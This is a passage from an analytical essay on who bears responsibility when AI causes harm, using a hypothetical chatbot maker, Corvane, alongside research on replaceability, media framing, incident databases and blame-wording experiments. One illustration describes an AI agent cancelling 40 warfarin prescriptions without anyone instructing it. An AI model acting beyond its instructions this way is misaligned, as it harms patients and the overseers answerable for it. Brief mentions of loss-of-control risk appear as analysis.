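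Anthropic sounded less resigned in June 2026. *When AI builds itself* says that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, "is not inevitable". It says that having the option to slow or pause would be good for the world, and it expects that Anthropic would do so if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It describes a pause by one lab as "achievable immediately" but says this would mainly change which lab is ahead. Fortune (2026) thought an agreement unlikely while three of the main labs were preparing to go public, and noted that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for its own listing the week before. A company gives up nothing by offering to stop if everyone else does, unless the others accept. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down and could not do it alone would make the same offer, so outsiders can't learn much about motives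 from it.

The same month, Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a law that would make independent testing mandatory for the largest models and let the government block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The power would cover four risks, which do not include bad advice about warfarin: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

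### Three claims in one word

People who call AI progress inevitable may be making any of three claims, and each rests on different assumptions.

| Claim | What has to be true | What follows for Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will build AI of some kind | Many people know the methods, and several groups have the money and a motive | Very little. Medical chatbots would exist, however Corvane tested its own |
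| AI will advance at about this pace | Investors keep paying, chips stay available, and no government or agreement slows the leaders | Corvane was under real pressure to launch soon |
| This company's choices make no difference | A rival would do the same thing, as soon and as dangerously, and restraint would not influence anyone else | Keeping the eight weeks of tests would not have protected patients |

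The claim that somebody will build AI is the easiest to defend, since companies in several countries already have. Amodei seems to mean this when he writes that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. But the transistor dates from 1947, so AI could be inevitable in this sense and still be delayed by decades.

The pace of AI progress depends on decisions that people are still making, and Amodei's own proposals rely on this. He wants democratic governments to deny advanced chips to autocracies, which he thinks could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and to use part of that lead to build AI more carefully. In the June essay on self-improvement, Anthropic also listed chip production, electricity and computing power as things that might slow progress. These views are inconsistent with a fixed timetable. Amodei's position is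 that governments can change the pace but a single company can't. This is coherent, but it shifts some of the responsibility to governments rather than removing it.

Anthropic can't accept the claim that one company's choices make no difference, because then there would be no point in having a safety-minded company among the leaders. Its position requires that leaving the race would change little, because others would build the technology nearly as fast, and that staying changes a lot, because it matters how the leaders build. Both could be true. But a company that justifies its existence by its influence on how AI is built has accepted responsibility for how it uses that influence, and it could hardly defend a shortened safety test by arguing that AI has been inevitable since the invention of the transistor.

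### If we don't, someone else will

The replaceability argument holds that a company's restraint would change little because a competitor would do whatever the company declined to do. This argument is much older than AI companies. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could get a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue it with more zeal. A person who counts only consequences will tell George to take the job. Williams thought this advice ignores the importance of George being the one who does the work.

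Even someone who counts only consequences has to do the sum. Suppose a company expects its release to cause an amount of harm *H*, and that if it holds back, a rival will cause the same harm with probability *p*. The expected harm that restraint prevents is

(1 − *p*) × *H* + *D*

where *D* is the value of any delay before the rival arrives. Say that Corvane's chatbot would seriously injure 100 people in its first year, and that there is a 90% chance that an equally bad chatbot would replace it five weeks later. Restraint then has a 10% chance of preventing all 100 injuries, which is worth 10 in expectation. It also has a 90% chance of preventing the injuries of those five weeks, about 9.6 of them, which is worth nearly 9 more. So even a company that is very likely replaceable would prevent about 19 injuries in the first year by holding back.

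A probability of 90% is also generous to Corvane. The *p* in the formula is the probability of the same harm, but people who make the argument often substitute the probability that somebody releases something, without saying so. For the customer to bleed anyway, the competitor would have to release its chatbot, Tillbrook would have to buy it, and that chatbot would have to make the same mistake about ibuprofen. If those chances are 95%, 70% and 50%, the probability of the harm is about a third, and restraint would have prevented about two thirds of the expected harm. Corvane's alternative was to test for five more weeks, not to shelve the chatbot forever, and it could then have competed for the same customers with a safer product.

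The calculation so far assumes that the rival would do exactly as much harm as the company it replaces. Anthropic worries that the rival would do more, and this version of the argument is the hardest to dismiss. If the rival's product would do one and a half times as much harm, and the rival appears with probability 0.9, the expected harm is 1.35*H* if the careful company drops out, compared with *H* if it stays. On paper, and ignoring any delay, dropping out would therefore increase the expected harm by about a third.

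That defence works only for a company that is more careful than whoever would replace it. Corvane lost most of its claim to be careful when it dropped the medical tests. Even a company that starts out careful weakens its justification for keeping up with its rivals each time it cuts a safeguard to do so, because it becomes less distinct from them.

The probability also depends on what the labs themselves do. If five labs each think that the others will release whatever happens, each may be right, and all five release, although together they could have prevented the harm. Each lab's conduct is part of the evidence that persuades the other four. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, raised this problem when Anthropic rewrote its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the new public reports on risk and argues that it is better for a company to be honest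 about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, *p* goes up, and Anthropic will have strengthened its argument for the change by making it.

Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for a real release. The company deciding whether to release usually estimates it, and that company makes more money if the number is high. After the release, nobody can observe what the rival would have done without it, so a wrong estimate is hard to catch.

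### Dividing responsibility among several labs

The formula estimates what restraint would achieve, not how responsible a company is for harm that did happen. The most obvious test of responsibility is to ask whether the harm would have happened without that company's release, but this test fails when there are several labs. If five labs release and any one release would have been enough for the harm, it would have happened even if one of them had held back, so by this test none of the five is responsible.

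In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that avoids this. They compared two elections with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result. If she wins 11–0, none of them could have done so alone, but it seems wrong to say that none of them had anything to do with it. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how far the actual situation is from one in which the person's choice would have been decisive. An actor's degree of responsibility is

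1/(*N* + 1)

where *N* is the fewest other facts that must change before this actor's choice decides the outcome. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter could tip the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In the 6–5 election nothing else has to change, and each supporter of the winner scores 1.

In the five-lab example, if any one release is enough to cause the harm, the other four labs would all have to hold back before the fifth lab's choice mattered, so *N* is 4 and each lab scores 1/5. If the harm takes three releases, perhaps because it only appears once the technology is in wide use, a lab's choice matters when exactly two others release. Two of the other four would have to hold back, so *N* is 2 and each lab scores 1/3. If all five releases are necessary, each lab scores 1.

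Adding competitors lowers each lab's score but never to zero. If there are a hundred labs and any one release is sufficient, each lab scores 1/100. Chockler and Halpern give a score of zero only to an act that was not a cause of the outcome. The scores also don't have to add up to a fixed total, as they would in a survey that uses forced allocation. In the case where three releases are needed, the five labs' scores add up to 5/3.

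These examples assume that every lab has already released. In the replaceability argument, the rival is usually someone who *would have* acted, and in that case the measure assigns the company much more responsibility. Chockler and Halpern count only facts that have to differ from what really happened. The competitor's chatbot never spoke to the customer on warfarin. If we keep that fact and remove Corvane's release, he does not get the bad advice. Nothing else had to change, so Corvane scores 1. Tillbrook also scores 1, since he would not have asked without its app. A cruder description could include only two facts, that Corvane was ready to serve Tillbrook and that the competitor was too. One of those would have to change, so Corvane would score 1/2. The result depends on which facts the description includes, and the formula doesn't specify how to choose them.

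A careful lab and a reckless one can get the same responsibility score, because the score doesn't depend on what they knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, blame, as the degree of responsibility an actor could expect to have, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live ammunition, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. If Corvane's executives thought there was a 20% chance that the untested chatbot would injure someone, and Corvane would be fully responsible if it did, their blame would be 0.2.

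This seems to reward ignorance, since executives who cancel the tests can keep their estimate low. Chockler and Halpern answer that the relevant beliefs may be those the actor should have had. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its side effects may not be to blame, unless he ought to have read about them in the journals. Corvane, which planned medical tests and then dropped them, would do badly by that standard.

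Derek Parfit objected to judging each act alone. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To exclude innocent bystanders, he limited the set to the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If any one of the five releases is enough to cause the harm, that group is all five labs. If three are needed, the rule works less well, because any three labs could have prevented the harm by holding back, and it is unclear which three to pick. Chockler and Halpern's measure works better in that case because it gives all five labs the same score.

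A lab could reply that both shooters wanted the man dead, whereas it joined the race to make the result safer. Parfit's principle allows this reply, since belonging to a harmful group shows only that an act may be wrong. But the lab would have to show that its presence reduced the harm the group did, which again depends on whether it is better than its replacement.

### Harms that come from competition

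Sometimes an AI harm comes from something several companies were doing and would have had trouble stopping. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticized the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, because it focuses attention on the last step before the harm, either the system that malfunctioned or the person who abused it. They wanted people to look at structure as well: how competition and other incentives lead people to build and use technology in risky ways, and how technology changes those incentives. For example, a race to deploy can lead every participant to accept risks that none would have chosen alone.

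A fatal crash from the year before fits their point. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her about six seconds earlier, but Uber kept automatic emergency braking off while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic stops. Someone who looks only at the last step before the crash will blame the software, or the safety driver, who was not watching the road. Earlier causes include Uber's decision to keep the braking off and the state of the industry, where several companies were trying to show that their cars drove smoothly and there were few rules about how to test them on public roads.

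Blaming a specific developer can hide the incentives that other developers share. Suppose Corvane's board dismisses the executives who cut the medical tests, and every newspaper names them. If the next chatbot company faces the same launch dates and no rule requires such tests, its executives may well make the same decision, and readers who thought the problem was Corvane will be surprised. Amodei calls the situation a trap because AI is "such a glittering prize" that human civilisation finds it very difficult to impose any restraint on it. He has an interest in saying so, but the incentives he describes are real.

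Still, a structural explanation differs from general framing. "AI is giving patients dangerous medical advice" leaves out both the companies and the pressure on them. "Several companies are racing to sell medical chatbots, and no law makes them test for drug interactions" names an industry-wide cause and shows who could address it. Legislators could require the tests, pharmacy chains could refuse to buy products without them, and investors could stop rewarding whoever launches first. This kind of explanation isn't deterministic, and it extends responsibility to more people while still holding Corvane responsible.

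Evidence can help show which explanation fits. If most of Corvane's competitors cut their medical tests in the same few months, competition is probably the main cause, and a story about Corvane alone would mislead. If the competitor with the announced launch date ran its medical tests in full, Corvane faced the same pressure as everyone else and handled it worse. A reporter would have to look at several companies to find out, which few reporters do when covering a single lawsuit.

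### Whether anyone can slow it down

The AI Now Institute, a research group that is very critical of the industry, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI's present direction reflects the power of a few companies and can be challenged politically. It says companies use the promise of superhuman AI to override objections, and use the race with China to win public support and fend off regulation. If so, companies help to maintain the rivalry and can't treat it purely as an outside force. This doesn't refute Amodei, because an argument that is convenient for the people who make it may still be true, and a company can exploit a race that really exists.

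Past restraint is better evidence. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) lists technologies that people have held back from despite their apparent value, including human cloning. Decades after Dolly the sheep was cloned, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a human baby. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely complied until attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safeguards the following year. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner. Britain and France built one anyway, as the replaceability argument would predict, but Concorde remained rare and left service in 2003, so the US lost little by holding back.

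These cases refute the idea that people always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because none of those technologies offered the prospect of nearly as much money or military advantage. Countries can also cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Anthropic insists on verification to guard against such cheating. Its June essay cites the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that verification is possible, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. That is a serious obstacle to a global pause, but hardly one to a national rule that a company must test a medical chatbot before selling it to pharmacies, since a government can enforce that rule without inspecting China.

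Some of the dispute is about what is supposed to be inevitable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider the technology transformative. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability, and they want institutions to reform accordingly. Someone who agrees with them can accept nearly everything Altman predicted about better models and still deny that Tillbrook had to put one in its app that spring. Their argument is more persuasive for pharmacies and hospitals than for harms that begin inside a lab, which don't depend on slow adoption by customers.

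In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI talked about slowing down. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

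Statements worded with "could" and "may" are not commitments, and a company can postpone a release while it continues to train the next model, so these statements are weak evidence that AI progress as a whole will slow. They are better evidence about individual releases, as is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Ten months after Amodei called substantially slowing the technology untenable, his company described the timing of its own models as something it could change. Anthropic's remark about internal models also means that the release date is not the only decision that matters. People can ask the same company separately why it trained a model, why it let its own staff and systems use it, and why it sold it to the public. "Someone else would have" may be a reasonable answer to one of those questions but not the others.

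## Studies of how news, companies and researchers describe AI

Altman's and Amodei's essays show how two chief executives write about AI, but not how common that style is. To find that out, researchers collect thousands of texts and count who or what they describe as acting. These counts can't show what readers conclude, which takes an experiment, or what the writers intended. A reporter who writes "AI thinks" may be promoting the technology, mocking it or keeping a headline short.

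### Who acts in the news

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles published from six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 to six months after. The articles came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. The researchers used a program to label the semantic frames in the 49,120 sentences that mention AI. A semantic frame is a type of situation with a set of roles. For example, the word "warning" evokes a situation in which a speaker warns about a topic. The program marks which words fill each role, so the researchers could count how often "AI" was a tool, a helper, a speaker or a thinker.

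"AI" appeared 2,709 times as an instrument that somebody used and 385 times, about a seventh as often, as the agent of an intentional act. Comparing only these two counts understates how often AI was described as the doer, because other frames also give it that role. For instance, it was a creator 285 times and an influence on events 307 times. Still, news writers often treat AI as a tool, and neither the instrument role nor the agent role became significantly more or less common after the launch.

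The researchers also counted sentences in which AI thinks, speaks or does something else that people normally do. These fell from 3.2% of the sentences before the launch to 2.3% after it, but their number rose from 190 to 1,011 because the news sites published much more about AI. Someone who read the news in general would therefore have met such wording far more often. At least a fifth of the 190 earlier sentences came from a fad of summer 2022, when image generators were new and sites ran items on what "AI thinks" Barbie would look like at 50. In an earlier version of the same collection, Ryazanov and Björklund (2024), in *Thesis Proposal*, found 609 cases of AI in the role of a thinking being. "Thinking" was the most common construction, with 87 cases, followed by "analysing" with 47 and "making decisions" with 39. Some of the 609 are fairly neutral, such as a remark that AI is good at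 recognizing patterns.

These percentages depend on who classifies the sentences. When two coders sorted samples of the human-like sentences by how strongly they humanised AI, they agreed on only 65% of those from before the launch and about 60% of those from after it. The coder with a background in computer science tended to see ordinary technical language where the other, a social scientist, saw writers treating a machine as a person.

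General framing did become more common in sentences about danger. Both coders read 400 of these, half from before the launch and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Sentences about a very broad or unspecified threat from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. But most of the overall rise seems to come from more specific dangers, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The method also skips any sentence that doesn't mention AI explicitly, so if a reporter wrote "AI is putting patients at risk" and then "Corvane cut its tests", only the first would count.

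*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) distinguishes between describing a model as an agent and describing it as having a mind, which critics often treat as the same habit. Of 18,032 articles that 15 outlets published between 2022 and 2024, 1,631 were mainly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Among those 1,631 articles, 742 (45.5%) described the model as an agent that did things, 144 (8.8%) used mentalistic wording, which attributes thought to the model, and none attributed feelings to it. Avoiding phrases like "the AI thinks" would therefore leave most agentive framing in place, including "the chatbot told a man he could take ibuprofen".

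Nguyen and Wischnewski found that mentalistic wording varied by outlet but not significantly by region. The New York Times, the Straits Times and the news agency AFP used more of it than expected. Some of this wording is hostile, as when a writer calls chatbots "bullshitters". That attributes a human vice to a machine but doesn't promote OpenAI, and counting mentalistic wording alone wouldn't distinguish it from hype.

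None of these figures measures how often a story about a harm names the developer, because an article can make ChatGPT the subject of every verb and still name OpenAI in every paragraph. ChatGPT appeared in 82.5% of the articles about language models, so most readers could have looked up who made it. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined whom the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal hold responsible for creating and solving ethical problems with generative AI. Both newspapers attributed responsibility to society more often than to individuals. In such research, "society" can include industry, government and the public, so sentences blaming OpenAI and sentences blaming weak regulation could fall in the same category.

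A more useful study would record whether each article about a specific harm names the developer, whether it names the deployer, and whether it mentions any decision that either of them made. The last item matters most because a sentence can name the developer without mentioning anything it decided, as in "OpenAI's ChatGPT gave a man dangerous advice".

Ryazanov and Björklund's example shows how hard it is to write a fair alternative. They contrast "Will AI steal your job?" with "Will the AI companies disrupt the job market?" The second question makes companies the actor instead of AI, but it also replaces "steal" with the milder "disrupt" and "your job" with "the job market". It doesn't name a company, and it may blame the wrong ones, since an employer usually decides whom to lay off.

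### How researchers list the risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks that its researchers extract from existing lists and classifications. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) code each risk by whether it is caused by a decision or action of humans or of an AI system. They follow the original document's wording without trying to correct it. The first version had 777 risks from 43 documents, and the March 2026 version has 1,725 from 74.

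| How the original document presents the risk | August 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system causes it | 51% | 42% |
| Humans cause it | 34% | 38% |
| Other or unclear | 15% | 21% |
| It arises before deployment | 10% | 13% |
| It arises after deployment | 65% | 62% |

The gap between AI and humans shrank from 17 percentage points to about 4. If the original 777 entries kept their codes, AI is the cause in about a third of the entries added since, and humans in about two fifths. Writers may have become more careful about whom they blame, or the team may have added different kinds of documents. The team also redefined "other" between the two versions, which makes the comparison less exact.

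Corvane's chatbot could fall in either category. The same event could be described as "AI gives patients dangerous advice", which makes the AI system the cause, or as "companies release medical chatbots without testing them", which makes humans the cause. "Humans" also includes both the criminal who clones a voice and the executive who cancels a test, so the 38% is not the share of risks that documents trace to developers. Competition between developers accounted for only 1% of the entries in the first version.

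The AI Incident Database, which also uses these categories, describes the code as recording "the entity responsible for the risk", but Slattery and colleagues recorded only what each document presented as the cause. They also read too much into the code when they suggest that regulators could address risks coded as human-caused through training requirements and those coded as AI-caused through technical standards. A regulator who followed that suggestion would be choosing remedies based on how each document worded the risk.

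Slattery and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that many risks come from interactions between people and AI systems, which a choice between the two can't capture, and that many "AI risks" require human intervention in design, development or governance. They haven't yet tested whether people outside the team would assign the same codes.

### What an incident database records

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harms and near-harms involving AI, and groups the reports about each event into one entry. Members of the public submit the reports and editors review them. Each entry has separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the parties allegedly harmed. Richards, Benn and Zilka note in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that the editors count anyone responsible for producing even part of the system as a developer.

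The warfarin case might produce this entry:

| Field | Entry | Is it in the headline "Chatbot tells man on warfarin he can take ibuprofen"? |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged developer | Corvane | No |
| Alleged deployer | Tillbrook | No |
| Alleged harmed party | The customer | Yes |

An editor who fills in these fields has to ask who made the chatbot and who put it in the app, but can record that nobody knows. The fields also let a researcher compare cases. If Corvane is the developer in ten entries about bad drug advice and its competitors are in none, the problem is probably Corvane. If the ten entries name ten different developers, "AI is giving patients dangerous medical advice" starts to look accurate. This is only a rough test, because the database relies on news reports, and reporters write more about famous companies. The three fields also leave out the decision to drop the medical tests,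 which a researcher would have to find in the reports.

A company may not respond even when it is identified. Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged only 48 of the incidents as having a response, generally a public acknowledgement from the developer or deployer. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both developed and deployed the system had few or no formal responses. The incidents that led to the most demands for action and new laws were mostly deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and nobody knew who had developed or deployed the systems used to make them.

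This doesn't mean that anonymity helps victims, because deepfakes differ from other incidents in many ways, including how obvious the wrongdoing is. A lack of tagged responses may also only mean that editors found none in the news. Even a blog post can count as a response, though it falls well short of accountability in Bovens's sense. Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. If so, the customer on warfarin might wait longer for an explanation than Tillbrook would.

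Even with separate fields, coders can disagree about who belongs in them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three databases into 9,001 incidents and identified the companies again from the original records and articles. They did this partly because the AI Incident Database had listed hackers who exploited Meta's AI system as deployers alongside Meta. They used the EU AI Act's definitions, under which a person who uses a system privately is not a deployer. Someone who makes a deepfake at home for fun could therefore be a deployer in one dataset and not in the other.

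Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a sample of the incidents. Their agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 on who had provided the system, but only 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Deployers such as Tillbrook are apparently harder to identify, even for a coder who is looking for them.

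### What companies write

Companies listed in the United States must disclose the risks that matter to investors in annual and quarterly filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each filing identifies the company because the company wrote it. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with the incidents, sorting both into the MIT repository's 24 types of risk. They found 1,901 incidents in which a company involved had filed both before and after the event.

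In half of these, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first type of risk but not the second.

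Many of the warnings companies give about their own products are general. Almost half of the matches that Allmendinger and colleagues judged valid rested on a broad sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and only 1% of incidents led to a revision that referred specifically to the incident. Some generality is unavoidable, because a company can't name an accident that hasn't happened yet. The law also requires companies to disclose what could hurt investors, so a filing that leaves out Turkish newspapers may meet that requirement without recording whom the company's products harmed.

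Critics have looked for deterministic language in statements about AI ethics. In 2019 Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark closely read seven prominent statements from OpenAI, the Partnership on AI and other groups, not all of them companies. In their reading, the statements present the arrival of AI as settled and focus on how experts can design it well. A reader could use a statement of this type to condemn Corvane for dropping its medical tests, but would find no reason in it to ask whether a pharmacy app needed a chatbot at all. Seven statements are enough to show that the pattern exists among well-known groups, but too few to show how common it is, and all seven predate ChatGPT.

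Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024), in *AI as “Unstoppable” and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*, analysed more than 1,200 items, including company statements, policy briefs, scholarly articles and media stories. Much of their argument concerns Lex Fridman, a podcaster who interviews technologists such as Altman. They call Fridman a vocal spokesperson for mainstream technologists in the AI industry, whose rhetoric they regard as technological determinism. They also find the replaceability argument, which holds that if we don't build AI, an enemy nation will.

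Tacheva and colleagues don't report how many of the items call AI inevitable, so their work describes the rhetoric but doesn't show how common it is. They think critics of AI use it as much as supporters do. A proper count would have to separate the different claims people make when they call AI inevitable. A speaker who means only that somebody will build it hasn't excused any company, but a coder who looks for the word "inevitable" would group that speaker with speakers who do excuse one.

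### Rules for writing about AI

Some critics have already proposed rules for describing AI. In March 2022 Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown University's law school, announced that the centre would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Its staff would describe each technology as specifically as they could, and say so when corporate or government secrecy kept them from understanding it. They would also name the companies that create and spread a product, and attribute agency to the people who build and use it, never to the technology.

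A year later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked AI labs in an open letter to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised large language models in a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", objected in a public statement. They thought the letter's talk of powerful digital minds distracted from what companies were already doing, and wrote that accountability lies with the builders and not with their artifacts. This is a good objection to some of the letter's language. But the signatories made a demand of particular companies even though they described the danger in general terms, so they were evidently aware of who was building the systems.

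Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) is aimed mostly at people who write laws. It recommends using verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for what a system does, and reserving "decide" for people and institutions whose acts have legal or material effects. Instead of "AI verifies identity", it recommends that a draft law specify which contractor runs the face-matching software, which developer trained it, on what data, and how close a match has to be. This is probably good advice for a statute, because a court can't enforce a testing duty against "AI", but newspapers have less room for such detail and a different purpose.

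The new verbs alone wouldn't change much, because "the system ranked her last" still makes the system the doer, just as "the system rejected her" does. Most of the benefit comes from the separate recommendation to name the developers and deployers. A writer who avoids humanlike verbs but doesn't name those responsible could even do harm. If Corvane announces that "an inaccurate output was generated", it attributes no human qualities to its chatbot, but it replaces agentive framing with agentless wording, and readers can't even tell that a chatbot was involved.

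A good objection to Tucker's last rule is that an agentive verb is sometimes the most accurate short description of what happened. Suppose Tillbrook lets an AI agent from Corvane manage repeat prescriptions, and the agent misreads a stock notice and cancels 40 orders for warfarin. Nobody at either company told it to. "An AI agent cancelled 40 prescriptions" is true. "Tillbrook cancelled 40 prescriptions" suggests that somebody at the pharmacy chose to, and "Corvane cancelled 40 prescriptions" is even more misleading.

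Using an active verb for an AI system doesn't have to imply that it has a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that a verb such as "says" can encourage readers to take ChatGPT for an intentional speaker. But it also proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that can act with some autonomy towards goals people have given it, without human-like intentions or moral responsibility. On that view, it is accurate to say that the agent cancelled the orders, but it makes no sense to blame it.

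Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that there may be an incentive to convince the public that AI models are "agentic", because this can shift blame from companies to opaque neural networks. Reporters can check the word against the facts by asking what the agent had permission to do, what instructions it had and whether a person had to approve its actions. If a Tillbrook manager clicked "approve" on all 40 cancellations, "the agent cancelled them" is misleading. If no one had to approve them, the wording is accurate, but the decision not to require approval belongs in the story.

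A writer can usually include both the AI's action and the companies involved: "Corvane's AI agent, which Tillbrook allowed to cancel orders without a pharmacist's approval, cancelled 40 warfarin prescriptions." The sentence keeps the AI agent as the subject of "cancelled", names both companies and mentions a choice Tillbrook made. It is too long for a headline but would fit in an article's first paragraph.

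On the first day, however, the reporter may not know about the approval step, just as nobody outside Corvane knew about the dropped tests. Tucker's rule about secrecy is the most useful one then. "Corvane would not say what medical testing it had done" names the company without accusing it of anything the reporter can't yet prove.

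## Wording experiments from outside AI

Rules like Tucker's would matter less if readers ignored grammar. To test this, researchers give different readers differently worded accounts of the same event and ask whom they blame. Much of this work concerns events unrelated to AI, such as a restaurant fire, a Super Bowl show, road crashes and police shootings.

### The napkin and the candle

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about Mrs. Smith, who gets up from a restaurant table and starts a fire. Half the students read that "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth", and the other half that "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". The two versions share all their nouns, verbs and adjectives. On a blame scale from 1 to 7, the first group gave Mrs. Smith 4.83 and the second 4.01. The first group also wanted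 her to pay $935 of the restaurant's $1,500 loss, and the second $689. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect.

Both versions are in the active voice, although Pullum found critics calling clauses like "The candle toppled" passive. In the first version, a person does something to an object, while in the second the object appears to act alone.

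Mrs. Smith might have owed more simply because the students blamed her more. To check, Fausey and Boroditsky gave the story to another 179 students and added that an independent panel had rated her blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. The average payment rose from $426 with the lowest rating to $974 with the highest, but the "she toppled" version still added $153 on average. If jurors behave the same way, wording could affect how much a company pays even after they agree on how much it was at fault.

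Readers may also be drawing a sensible inference. A witness who says "the candle toppled" instead of "she toppled the candle" may be hinting that it wasn't her fault. Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge that participants may respond to such hints. A later experiment, *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, gives some reason to think the hints are informative. Participants watched someone cause damage and then described it, and those who thought the person had meant to do it were more likely to choose wording with a doer. So a reader who sees "Corvane cut its tests" may suspect that the reporter has found evidence against Corvane. The wording would still affect blame, but the reader would not be making a mistake.

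Evidence from real trials has the same problem. In the records of London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913, Fausey and Boroditsky found guilty verdicts in 77% of cases containing the phrase "burned it" and 57% of cases containing "it burned". The wording may have swayed the court, or witnesses may have said "burned it" when the defendant had obviously done it.

The napkin result has held up fairly well in English. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, found that the wording affected both blame and financial liability among American undergraduates, and that the protagonist's race did not significantly change these effects. Tonković and colleagues (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two experiments in English and Croatian, with methods fixed in advance. The English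 experiments succeeded and the Croatian ones gave inconsistent results, so FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*. Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, tested more accident stories in Croatian and found that the wording affected blame in only some of them and the penalty in none. The effect on financial liability looks less dependable than the effect on blame, and both may depend on the language and the story.

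### Road crashes

A crash usually involves at least two people, so the wording of a report can shift blame from one to the other. In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) gave each of 999 people one of three reports of a crash that killed a pedestrian. One report focused on the pedestrian and one on the driver. The third, called thematic, added context about other crashes, an idea borrowed from research on television news.

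Pedal Love's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2020), a summary for campaigners, reports that switching to the driver-focused text reduced blame on the victim by 30%. The thematic version slightly lowered blame on the driver and raised blame on "other" factors. Jalopnik's *Words Apparently Matter When It Comes To Car Crashes* reports that 93.4% of people who read the thematic version supported changes to infrastructure.

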